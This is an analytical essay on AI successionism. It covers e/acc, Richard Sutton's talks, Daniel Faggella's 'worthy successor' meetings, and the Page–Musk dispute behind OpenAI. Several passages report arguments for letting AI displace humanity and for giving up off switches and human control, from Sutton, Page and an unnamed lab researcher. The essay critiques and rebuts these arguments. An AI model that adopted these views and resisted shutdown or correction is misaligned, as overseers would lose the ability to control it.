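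The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed more of the language. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) he wrote of a "techno-capital upward spiral", and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". The list also includes Land, whom Andreessen has called his favourite philosopher. But the manifesto describes the techno-capital machine as perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and says that it works for us, whereas Land thinks we work for it.

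Andreessen and Tan appear to have adopted e/acc's optimism, faith in markets and dislike of regulation, but not its indifference to biology. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) considers the faith in markets the most worrying part of e/acc, more so than its faith in technology. According to Mother Jones, Jezos called charity a waste because a charity does not grow by itself as a corporation does, while Andreessen argued that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, which gave him a reason to favor this conclusion apart from e/acc's argument from thermodynamics.

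Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses e/acc as a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. That seems about right for Andreessen and Tan. It fits Verdon less well, because someone who only wanted less regulation would gain nothing by announcing that he had no special loyalty to biological life. But Verdon had ordinary motives too. He founded a company, Extropic, to build very efficient computers, and Tan invested in it. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* says that Verdon started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements".

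### "Doomer" as an insult

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, or whom others accuse of expecting it. Jasmine Sun has described it as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told 80,000 Hours that this applies mainly to start-ups and their investors, and less to the big AI companies, where plenty of the staff are doomers. Many people in the start-up world believe that only technology has ever made anyone prosperous. To them, a person who wants to slow AI down sounds like someone who would have kept everyone as peasants. This belief is much more widespread than e/acc, though Sun thinks accelerationists did a lot to turn "doomer" into a slur.

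She also sees a trend she calls vice signalling, in which founders advertise harm as daring. Her examples are Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". She thinks that when caution looks timid and embarrassing, impressionable young people avoid safety work they might otherwise have chosen.

This is plausible, but Sun names nobody who made such a choice. The money at AI companies draws young researchers in the same direction, and the two influences would be hard to separate. She also says that technical safety work still has funding and considerable prestige, partly because eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the risks, and partly because companies have trouble selling models that misbehave.

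Sun worries more about independent journalists and policy researchers. Many of their colleagues also mock people who take the risk of extinction seriously, but because they suspect them of spreading the companies' hype. Investors may therefore call an independent writer on AI risk a doomer while other reporters call them a shill. In Washington, she says, Andreessen and the investor David Sacks have made "doomer" a more effective insult by associating AI safety with "woke" regulation.

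A lot of this is probably posturing. A shocking slogan is cheap publicity for a start-up, and Beff Jezos was a character Verdon played. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* describes the man who came to argue as almost a different person, a "Good Jezos". But Verdon also wrote out his reasons at length and built a company, which suggests he meant at least some of it. The insult can also do harm when nobody means it very seriously, because a student may still avoid safety research if it seems uncool.

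### The movement in 2026

Early in 2026, about a hundred people went to a San Francisco mansion to see Land, who had not appeared in public in the United States since 2016. The founder of the image-generation company Midjourney hosted the party, and the founder of a hedge fund that trades using AI paid for Land's flight. Later that night, according to the article that Kritik Bakis reposted, a group of mostly very young guests gathered around him at a fire pit. Many said they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. They asked what the point of politics or having children was if humanity was doomed. The musician Grimes told him, "I feel an incredible urge to make it stop and see beauty more." Land predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful.

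The guest list doesn't show how many of the guests agreed with Land, because people will go to a party to see a famous eccentric out of curiosity. The reporter thought the guests seemed unsure about the world they were building and wanted Land to tell them what came next.

The movement's better-known allies have focused more on politics and investment. *The no-human future* reports that industry figures close to e/acc supported Donald Trump's 2024 campaign with donations and many memes, and that by late 2025 Andreessen was advising the White House. Vox adds that Verdon's investors include Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes "network states", new self-governing communities that would compete for members and capital. Verdon praised the idea in 2022 because he expected this competition to work like evolution.

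These activities could weaken safety by making AI harder to regulate, although no AI company seems to be on record as having dropped a particular test or safeguard because of e/acc. They are also weak evidence that anyone wants humanity replaced, because an investor who only wanted AI companies to grow faster would have had good reason to do most of the same things.

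## Richard Sutton and the Worthy Successor meetings

Richard Sutton also thinks machines will take over and people should welcome it, but his argument doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He is a professor at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying things and getting rewards. In March 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. He is probably the most eminent scientist to defend AI successionism openly.

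### Why Sutton expects succession

In 2023 Sutton gave a talk called "AI succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical article, quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. He explained his reasons two years later to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

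1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last seem doubtful. People who disagree about how to run the world can still agree on one thing. During the Cold War, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union both helped to eradicate smallpox. The last step doesn't describe individual people well, since the cleverest seldom run countries. It works better for species. Chimpanzees' survival now depends largely on what humans decide, and the gap between us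 and a superintelligence might be more like the gap between chimpanzees and us. But a machine's intelligence would bring it power only if it had goals of its own and enough freedom to pursue them, and its makers have some say in both.

Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel good about it, partly because he thinks humans are about to understand their own minds after trying for thousands of years. He also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People have children, for example, without knowing how intelligence works. AIs will be designed, and will design other AIs. Sutton ranks this shift from replication to design with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. He says we can choose whether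 to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David Price on people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". In the extracts reprinted by Slashdot, Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He said that most species go extinct eventually, and that if we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought our end would be OK.

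This is close to what he was saying in 2015, so the old remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote seems to reflect a lasting opinion. That opinion is conditional, though, and Sutton did not tell Price that we are holding the universe back. The point about DNA also doesn't address most people's objection, because people who don't want to be killed are rarely thinking about their DNA.

### Children and off switches

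Sutton told Price that AIs are like children, and argued against controlling them by asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Moravec had used the same comparison to make machines sound like heirs.

A switch that turned off a child would kill her, but an AI's operators can save its program, stop it, look for the fault and restart it, which is more like sedating a patient. If the AI had feelings or plans of its own, stopping it might still wrong it, and leaving it off forever might be as bad as killing it. That would be a reason to use the switch rarely and carefully, but not to do without one.

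Parents also have duties to other people. They stop a toddler from biting other toddlers, and if they learn that their grown-up son plans to poison a reservoir, they ought to call the police. Parents can't switch their children off, but every society has police, courts and prisons, which work because no one person is much stronger than everyone else. They might not work against a superintelligence that could run as thousands of copies. If its makers gave up their off switch out of respect for it, there might be nobody left who could stop it from harming people.

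Parents also know roughly what a child will be like before she is born, because billions of children have come before her. She will get hungry and tired, want company, and almost certainly grow fond of somebody. Her parents then have almost twenty years to watch her before she can do much damage. Whoever makes the first superintelligence will have no earlier ones to learn from, and may have much less time to watch it.

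Sutton might answer that we will understand AIs better than we understand children, because we design them. If he is right, the makers can choose what the machines will want, so they are more responsible for the result than any parent. If he is wrong, the makers know less than a parent does. Neither case supports giving up the switch. Sutton's research seems closer to the second case. He wants machines that learn from their own experience, and an engineer could understand exactly how such a machine learns without knowing what it will end up wanting.

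Patel objected that kinship isn't very reassuring. The Nazis were human, and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He suggested bringing up AIs the way decent parents bring up children, to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values we can all agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that this doesn't stop anyone from giving their children a good education.

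### What Sutton recommends

Sutton advised Patel that people should try to make the future good without feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He said they should work on "local goals", such as their own lives and families, because it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go their way, and people who insist on different futures will end up fighting. He also said it was very important that any change be voluntary rather than imposed.

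Sutton thinks that most people have little to lose, because they already have no influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. An episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, takes its title from this view. Sutton is right that one citizen controls very little. But the people who control the weapons need food, air and other people, and even a tyrant usually needs living subjects, while a machine might need none of these things.

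Sutton's advice about local goals is also harder to accept because his own work is so ambitious. He is trying to discover how intelligence works, and he says that discovery leads to the takeover. If he succeeds, he will have done more to decide the global future than almost anyone who argues about it.

Voluntary change is a good principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice not to resist. Suppose that half of humanity wants succession and the other half doesn't. The change is voluntary for the second half only if they can refuse and enforce their refusal, which they can't do if the machines have all the power. Following the principle would require people to keep a good deal of control, at least until everyone affected had agreed.

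Sutton doesn't necessarily want to hand over control soon. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a Toronto conference in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents one day. That leaves time for tests, though he did not tell Patel how anyone would know when a machine was ready.

His practical work sounds much tamer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he spent three years at Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and left to start his own, Oak Lab. He wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, less power than many light bulbs use. In July 2026 he spoke to journalists at the same conference where he had given his talk on succession, and Jin (2026) gives his answers in Chinese in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. He described a "robot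 kindergarten" in Beijing, run by his non-profit institute and a partner company, where sturdy robots will be free to fall over and bump into things for months, as small children do. The hope is to raise them until they can join and serve human society, and he expects robots to help care for the elderly. He also said that sharing knowledge openly makes misuse less likely.

A robot trained to serve people is very different from a successor that nobody may switch off. Perhaps Sutton was thinking only of the next few years, or was being tactful. Machines that keep learning after deployment also pose a separate safety problem, because a robot that passes its tests in March may have learned something by June that would make it fail them.

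### The meetings in San Francisco and New York

Sutton was the second guest in a podcast series on the "worthy successor", Daniel Faggella's term for an AI so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. Faggella founded and runs Emerj, which does market research on AI, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. A later guest was Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as Faggella notes in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*.

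In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco on the "posthuman transition", in which humanity would give up its power, or perhaps its existence, to a superior intelligence. Futurism quotes a LinkedIn post in which Faggella, describing his own event, said that founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion had come, along with most of the leading philosophers of AGI. He said he held the event because people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it "because the incentives don't permit it". Someone who wanted to prevent that outcome could have held a meeting for the same reason.

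The second meeting, held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, was by invitation only. Sigal Samuel, who covered it for Vox, could attend on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers among the people she quoted. She reports that attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the American government's AI policy.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. In his own speech, which got loud applause, Faggella said that people could tie their moral hopes for ever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

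Afterwards a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then be let "off the leash" to direct its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further and said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them.

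This man may have thought his view through for years, or he may have been enjoying himself at a party. Nobody outside can ask him, or find out whether he works on safety tests or on advertising, because of the terms on which Samuel attended. His consolation is weak, since a library also preserves human writing and few people would accept being killed because a library would survive them. It would be weaker still if Sutton got his way, because Sutton regrets that the industry has relied so much on human data and wants machines to learn from experience instead.

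Attending doesn't show agreement either. Carson attended, and Samuel found that not everyone on the balcony called themselves a successionist. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind.

### What would make a successor worthy

In New York, Faggella compared humanity to a torch and consciousness to its flame, by which he meant the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. He suggested that nothing else in the universe may be as rare or as precious. Humans carry the flame now, but he said AI might carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine. If so, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

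This gives him two main tests for a successor. It has to be conscious, and it has to keep expanding what he calls potentia, roughly all the powers by which living things survive and act. A machine that felt nothing would fail the first test however clever it was, and one that sat in permanent bliss and never did anything new would fail the second.

Comparing succession to passing a torch makes it look easier than it is. A runner can see whether the next torch has caught fire, but nobody can yet look at a machine and see whether it is conscious. The runner also survives the handoff, and the first torch can keep burning after it lights the second. So even if AI carries consciousness to other galaxies, it doesn't follow that anyone on Earth has to die.

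Taken strictly, Faggella's standard rules out most ways of building a superintelligence. If consciousness is that valuable, the worst thing anyone could do is replace the only beings known to have it with machines that lack it. His supporters should therefore want to be very sure that any machine capable of taking over would be conscious before they build it.

Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that a superintelligence built now has a 20% chance of being worthy, that fifty years of research would raise this to 90%, and that a failed attempt is final. Suppose too that in each of those years humanity has one chance in a thousand of destroying itself some other way. It will then last the fifty years with a probability of 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.95, and waiting gives

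0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86,

an 86% chance of a worthy successor instead of 20%. The value of the successor doesn't appear in the comparison, because it multiplies both sides and cancels. So however wonderful the successor would be, that is no argument for hurrying (a delay of fifty years is trivial beside the billions that it might last). To justify haste, one has to believe that humanity is likely to destroy itself soon, that the research won't help, or that somebody careless will build the machine anyway. Plenty of people in the industry believe the last of these, but it has nothing to do with worthy successors.

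Faggella told TechTarget's podcast that there should be the right amount of AI regulation. Few people would dispute that, so his public position on policy doesn't show whether he would draw this conclusion.

### Objections and replies

Samuel objects to the idea of cosmic value itself. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that "we're valuable to us". If she is right, nobody can judge from outside every point of view that humans should make way for something better.

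A successionist could reply that conscious machines would be someone too, and that their lives would matter to them. Samuel's principle doesn't exclude this, though the machines, like Shiller's artificial creatures, don't exist yet. Forethought, a research organisation, has outlined a different reply, which argues for handing the future to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy. On this argument, if there are moral truths to discover, a world that fixes something like current human values in place probably misses almost all the value it could have had. The outline also raises the worry that these truths might be strange and alien, and bad by our current standards.

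Others admit they are partial to humans. *Why I am not a successionist* argues from a preference for one's own kind, like the preference people have for their families. Successionists call this speciesism, and a racist could defend racism in a similar way. Scott Alexander answers that charge in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than we are and with hopes and dreams of their own, coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would want to fight them off. He also argues that Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out were not being racist, since they had a right to their lives, as we do.

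Alexander is not against succession in every form. He could accept AI heirs more easily if they met certain conditions:

- They are conscious. If they aren't, he thinks the loss might be total.
- They are many distinct individuals and not one enormous hive mind.
- They care about art, science and philosophy for their own sake. A machine that wanted only paperclips would study physics, but it would have no use for music.
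- They don't replace us by force.

He doesn't expect machines to meet these conditions by default. He argues that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If he is right, successionists who oppose alignment are opposing the work needed to create the successor they want.

The condition about force may be too weak. In Alexander's hopeful version of the future, humans perhaps die out without being attacked, because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". But a company that designed such machines to be irresistible would bear some of the blame, and people who wanted grandchildren could reasonably object that nobody had asked them.

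One defender of succession, writing online in 2026, argues from ordinary affection rather than cosmic considerations. He suggests that fifty years from now, someone might know an AI that is compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and prefer to have it as a descendant instead of having children. He argues that anyone who expects to believe this correctly in fifty years, without having been tricked or addicted, might as well start believing it now. But people can't know today which of their future opinions will be correct, and they have some reason to distrust opinions about AI that they form while living with a very charming one. The example also involves only one person's choice about one family, which leaves everyone else free to have children.

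The same writer defends the idea of improving on nature. He describes an artificial forest with trees the size of redwoods, some of them bearing peaches, with fireflies to light the paths, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone. But he says he wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. That is also a good argument for keeping humans, who, unlike forests, can object to being replaced.

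### Torres on the label

More writers have discussed successionism this year, among them Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that both make successionism look like the only movement in Silicon Valley that would end our species. Many transhumanists reject successionism because they want to become the new beings themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear in that future too, because they would use up resources and be useless to the posthumans in charge.

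The distinction is real, as the mixed company on the New York balcony shows. But Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", which is too broad. Torres describes a "coexistence view", whose supporters want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people, and argues that coexistence couldn't last. That may be true, but someone who wrongly expects it to last would be mistaken about the future without wanting anyone to die out. The argument also depends on the assumption that the powerful keep only what is useful to them. People have often treated weaker peoples that way, but they also look after the very old and set land aside for wolves.

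Alexander gives a different reason to doubt the transhumanists: the merger may never happen. Surgeons could have implanted swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wanted them to. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking follow the same pattern, a person merged with an AI will soon be worse at them than the AI alone. The biologist's select group might then survive the transformation but already be obsolete, and of Sutton's two possibilities, AIs and augmented humans, only AIs would last.

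### Whether they despise people

The talk that Jaron Lanier has heard among AI researchers comes closest to contempt. He told Price that some of them think people "are infested with a reprehensible mind virus" that makes them favour humans over AI. He had also heard at conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species. These are moral complaints about people, but unusual ones, because the alleged fault is too much loyalty to each other.

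Price attributes the cheerfulness to a distaste for the human body and a belief that might makes right. The second fits Sutton's question of why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. It fits Faggella less well, because a powerful machine that felt nothing would fail his test for a worthy successor.

The writer David Shapiro, who used to hold similar views, thinks that Faggella's outlook is rooted in misanthropy. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says that it requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable. But the torch argument requires only that humanity be inferior to its successor, and Faggella could make it even if humans were morally faultless. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Faggella told Price that moral value would not reside for ever in "opposable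 thumbs", which belittles humans but doesn't accuse them of wickedness.

Sutton comes a little nearer to misanthropy. He told Patel that the current state of things is "pretty bad" and that humanity has not had "a super good track record", which made him more open to change. He immediately added that humanity may be the best thing there has been. He doesn't argue, as Dietrich did, that human failings are everywhere and too deep to cure, so he isn't a misanthrope in Cooper's sense.

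Judging by their public statements, then, neither man is a misanthrope in the defined sense. Like Michael Druggan, they compare us with something they expect to be greater, and Sutton's openness to change adds a slight reformist motive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists, citing Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction while remaining open to our replacement.

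### What the companies have done about it

Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is mostly about who attended the meetings. Employees who hold the view may have adopted it after they were hired, as Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*.

None of these writers describes a guest who later argued against a safety test at work, or a manager who agreed. This could have happened without anyone hearing of it, since the meetings were private and the companies are secretive. The guests may also have done exactly what they would have done anyway, because an engineer at Anthropic who privately thinks that AI should inherit the galaxy still has to work with colleagues, report to a manager and meet a release schedule.

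Sutton has more freedom than they do. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics* complained in 2023 that he was given a partnership at Keen instead of being shunned for his views. Landymore points out that he doesn't run a big technology company or design its models, though he does now run a small one. Sutton told the journalists in Shanghai that raising money for Oak Lab was going quite well, despite Shapiro's prediction that "No AI God will get investors". His investors presumably want a machine that learns cheaply, whatever he hopes it will become, and he will be able to decide whether it has an off switch.

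## Larry Page, Elon Musk, OpenAI and xAI

Larry Page was running Google when he defended something close to Richard Sutton's view, so he was in a much better position than Sutton to act on it. He was arguing with his friend Elon Musk, who has since testified that OpenAI exists because of what Page called him. Musk later started a rival company, xAI. He has said more loudly than almost anyone in the industry that he is on humanity's side, and OpenAI and xAI give some idea of how far he acts on that in practice.

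Page and Musk had been close, and Musk often slept at Page's house when he visited Silicon Valley. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, recalls that in 2014 Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", and Page called that a worthy goal, which suggests that he cared whether people survived.

### What the witnesses remember

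The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, gives the fullest account of the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). He dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley. Page and Musk debated the future of AI into the early hours while a growing group of guests listened. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital minds would not destroy everything people value. More than once, Page called Musk "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior to carbon-based life.

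Tegmark is probably the best witness, though he was not neutral. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and at the institute's conference in January 2015 Musk had pledged to fund a research programme on the subject. But Tegmark describes Page as thoughtful and friendly, and he published his account seven years before Musk sued OpenAI.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, also places Page at the party, which was for Musk's 44th birthday. The newspaper interviewed two people who had attended, and a reader's comment under *OpenAI Email Archives* quotes its description of the scene. In this version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. That sounds harsher than what Tegmark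 heard, though the remark about merging suggests that Page expected people to have some part in the future.

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, places a very similar quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. Tegmark was present at the argument he describes and gives an exact date, so 2015 is more likely for that one, but Musk and Page may well have argued about this more than once. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he and Page used to talk about AI safety late into the night at Page's house.

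In that interview, which Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* describes, Musk said that Page wanted "a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", and complained that Page did not take safety seriously enough. He also accepted the insult, saying "Yeah, I'm fully a specist", according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk testified under oath in April 2026 that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. This is a stronger view than the one in Tegmark's account, where Page didn't expect that to happen. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who expects a good outcome can still give a cheerful answer to a hypothetical question about a bad one. But the difference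 matters, because evidence of danger could change the mind of an optimist who takes risks because he doesn't believe in them, while it would not much trouble someone who really didn't mind extinction.

According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?*, Page has neither confirmed nor denied Musk's story of the "digital god". His silence is weak evidence either way, since he may not want to argue with Musk in public.

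Musk had an interest in telling the jury this story, because it showed him standing up for humanity while he was seeking more than $150 billion. Tegmark had published the insult in 2017 and Musk had told Carlson about it before suing, so Musk didn't invent the story for the trial. But by 2023 he was starting a competitor to Google and OpenAI, which already gave him a reason to make Page sound reckless.

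Page is better described as having a transcendence motive and great confidence in machines than as condemning humanity, which none of the witnesses says he did. Tegmark reports that Page also feared a military takeover of AI and worried that paranoia would delay the digital utopia.

### The charge of speciesism

At dinner earlier that evening, Page had told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Tegmark agrees as far as danger is concerned, because if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. But Page's insult depends on whether machines would be conscious. A machine that feels nothing presumably has no interests to neglect, so preferring people to it would not be a prejudice.

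If the machines were conscious, Page would have a point, since being made of silicon is a poor reason to disregard someone's suffering. But Musk could have agreed with that and still objected to a machine that kills everyone, as Scott Alexander's example of the invading aliens suggests.

Musk's views also partly overlapped with Page's. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". That is fairly close to the merger that Page is said to have predicted. Musk also compared AI to a very clever child in his testimony, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He said that you can't control the child when it grows up, but you can instil values such as honesty. Sutton and Moravec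 also called the machines our children, though Musk used the comparison to explain what worried him.

### Whether OpenAI exists because of the remark

Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" The dates make this hard to take literally. On 25 May 2015, almost eight weeks before the Napa party, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces these messages.

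On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement" and five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern the project. Musk replied that he agreed on everything, so he had accepted the outline of OpenAI more than three weeks before the party. The emails also cast doubt on his testimony that he had come up with the idea, since the first surviving proposal is Altman's.

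Musk could still defend a weaker claim, that the quarrel in July may have made him more generous. Agreeing to a plan by email did not require any money, but in November 2015 he urged Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to the *New York Times* account, he later called the insult "the last straw", which implies that he had earlier grievances. If Isaacson's date is right, Page might also have insulted him before Altman wrote to him.

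Musk distrusted Page well before 2015. Thier reports from Isaacson's book that, before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk urged Demis Hassabis not to sell to Google, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk told Carlson that OpenAI grew out of a series of late-night conversations that convinced him Page was careless. Given his earlier distrust, that account seems much more plausible than the one he gave in court, where he described a single insult.

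The emails of 2015 and 2016 give other reasons for creating OpenAI, and none mentions the insult. In December 2015 Musk drafted an opening statement for OpenAI about spreading AI widely so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". The following April, when a journalist asked about his fears, he told an aide that AI's power should not belong to any one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Both statements express a worry about which humans will control AI, which a person could have without ever having met a successionist.

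The emails also show rivalry. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped". He complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind was Hassabis's company, and nothing in Hassabis's recorded views suggests that he wanted people replaced. One commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives* guessed that Musk could have swapped the story about Page for another criticism of his competitors, because people like him want to do the most important thing themselves and believe they would do it better. The emails about DeepMind support that guess. Another commenter thought Musk and Altman sincerely cared about the outcome for humanity but reasoned in their own favour, which also seems right. The two explanations are hard to separate, because under either one Musk would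 find a reason not to leave AI to somebody else.

The friendship seems to have ended because Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, as OpenAI's chief scientist. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after the hire. By Musk's account, then, Page was still talking to him for some months after calling him a speciesist.

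### The struggle for control

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and they discussed creating a company. Musk wanted to run it. That September he proposed that he have "initial control" but said this would soon change, because a board of perhaps sixteen people would leave him with about a quarter of the influence.

Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured. They wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that he himself was worried Hassabis might create one. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiations had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until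 they firmly committed to staying.

This exchange is good evidence because the participants weren't writing for a trial. It applies Musk's own argument to Musk. If the danger is that one person will control AGI, good intentions are a weak safeguard, since people can change their minds once they have power. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* says the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive. Altman testified in 2026 that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman called this "hair-raising", though as a defendant he had a strong incentive to remember it that way.

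Musk's fear of Google then led him to argue for moving faster. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The next morning Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as the only way to compete. He admitted that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

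Musk left that February. KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily record of the trial, gives two accounts of the meeting where he told staff he was leaving. Brockman testified that Musk said he would not work on safety at Tesla because the most important thing was catching up, and that there was no purpose "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". Josh Achiam, a researcher, recalled telling Musk in front of everyone that racing towards AGI seemed reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues later gave him a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic, presented it.

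Both witnesses have a financial interest in OpenAI. Achiam's stake is worth more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyer said that Brockman's could be worth more than $30 billion. But their accounts fit what Musk was writing at the time. Achiam also credited Musk with a serious motive. He thought Musk wanted to build AGI very fast out of fear that whoever else got it would do the wrong thing with it.

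Rivlin (2025) writes in *AI Valley* that the race had always been personal for Musk. That may be so, but wounded pride and concern for humanity each gave him a reason to beat Google.

### The verdict of May 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. OpenAI's lawyers called this sour grapes and said that Musk cared about winning the race with Google, not about whether OpenAI was a non-profit. On 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks in Oakland, California, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was two to three years, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

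Jurors had to decide when the time limit for Musk's lawsuit began. They could do that without deciding why anyone founded OpenAI, whether Musk was motivated by concern for humanity or by jealousy of a competitor, whether Altman had betrayed him, or what Page said in Napa. The trial is still useful as evidence because of the emails it made public and what people admitted on the witness stand.

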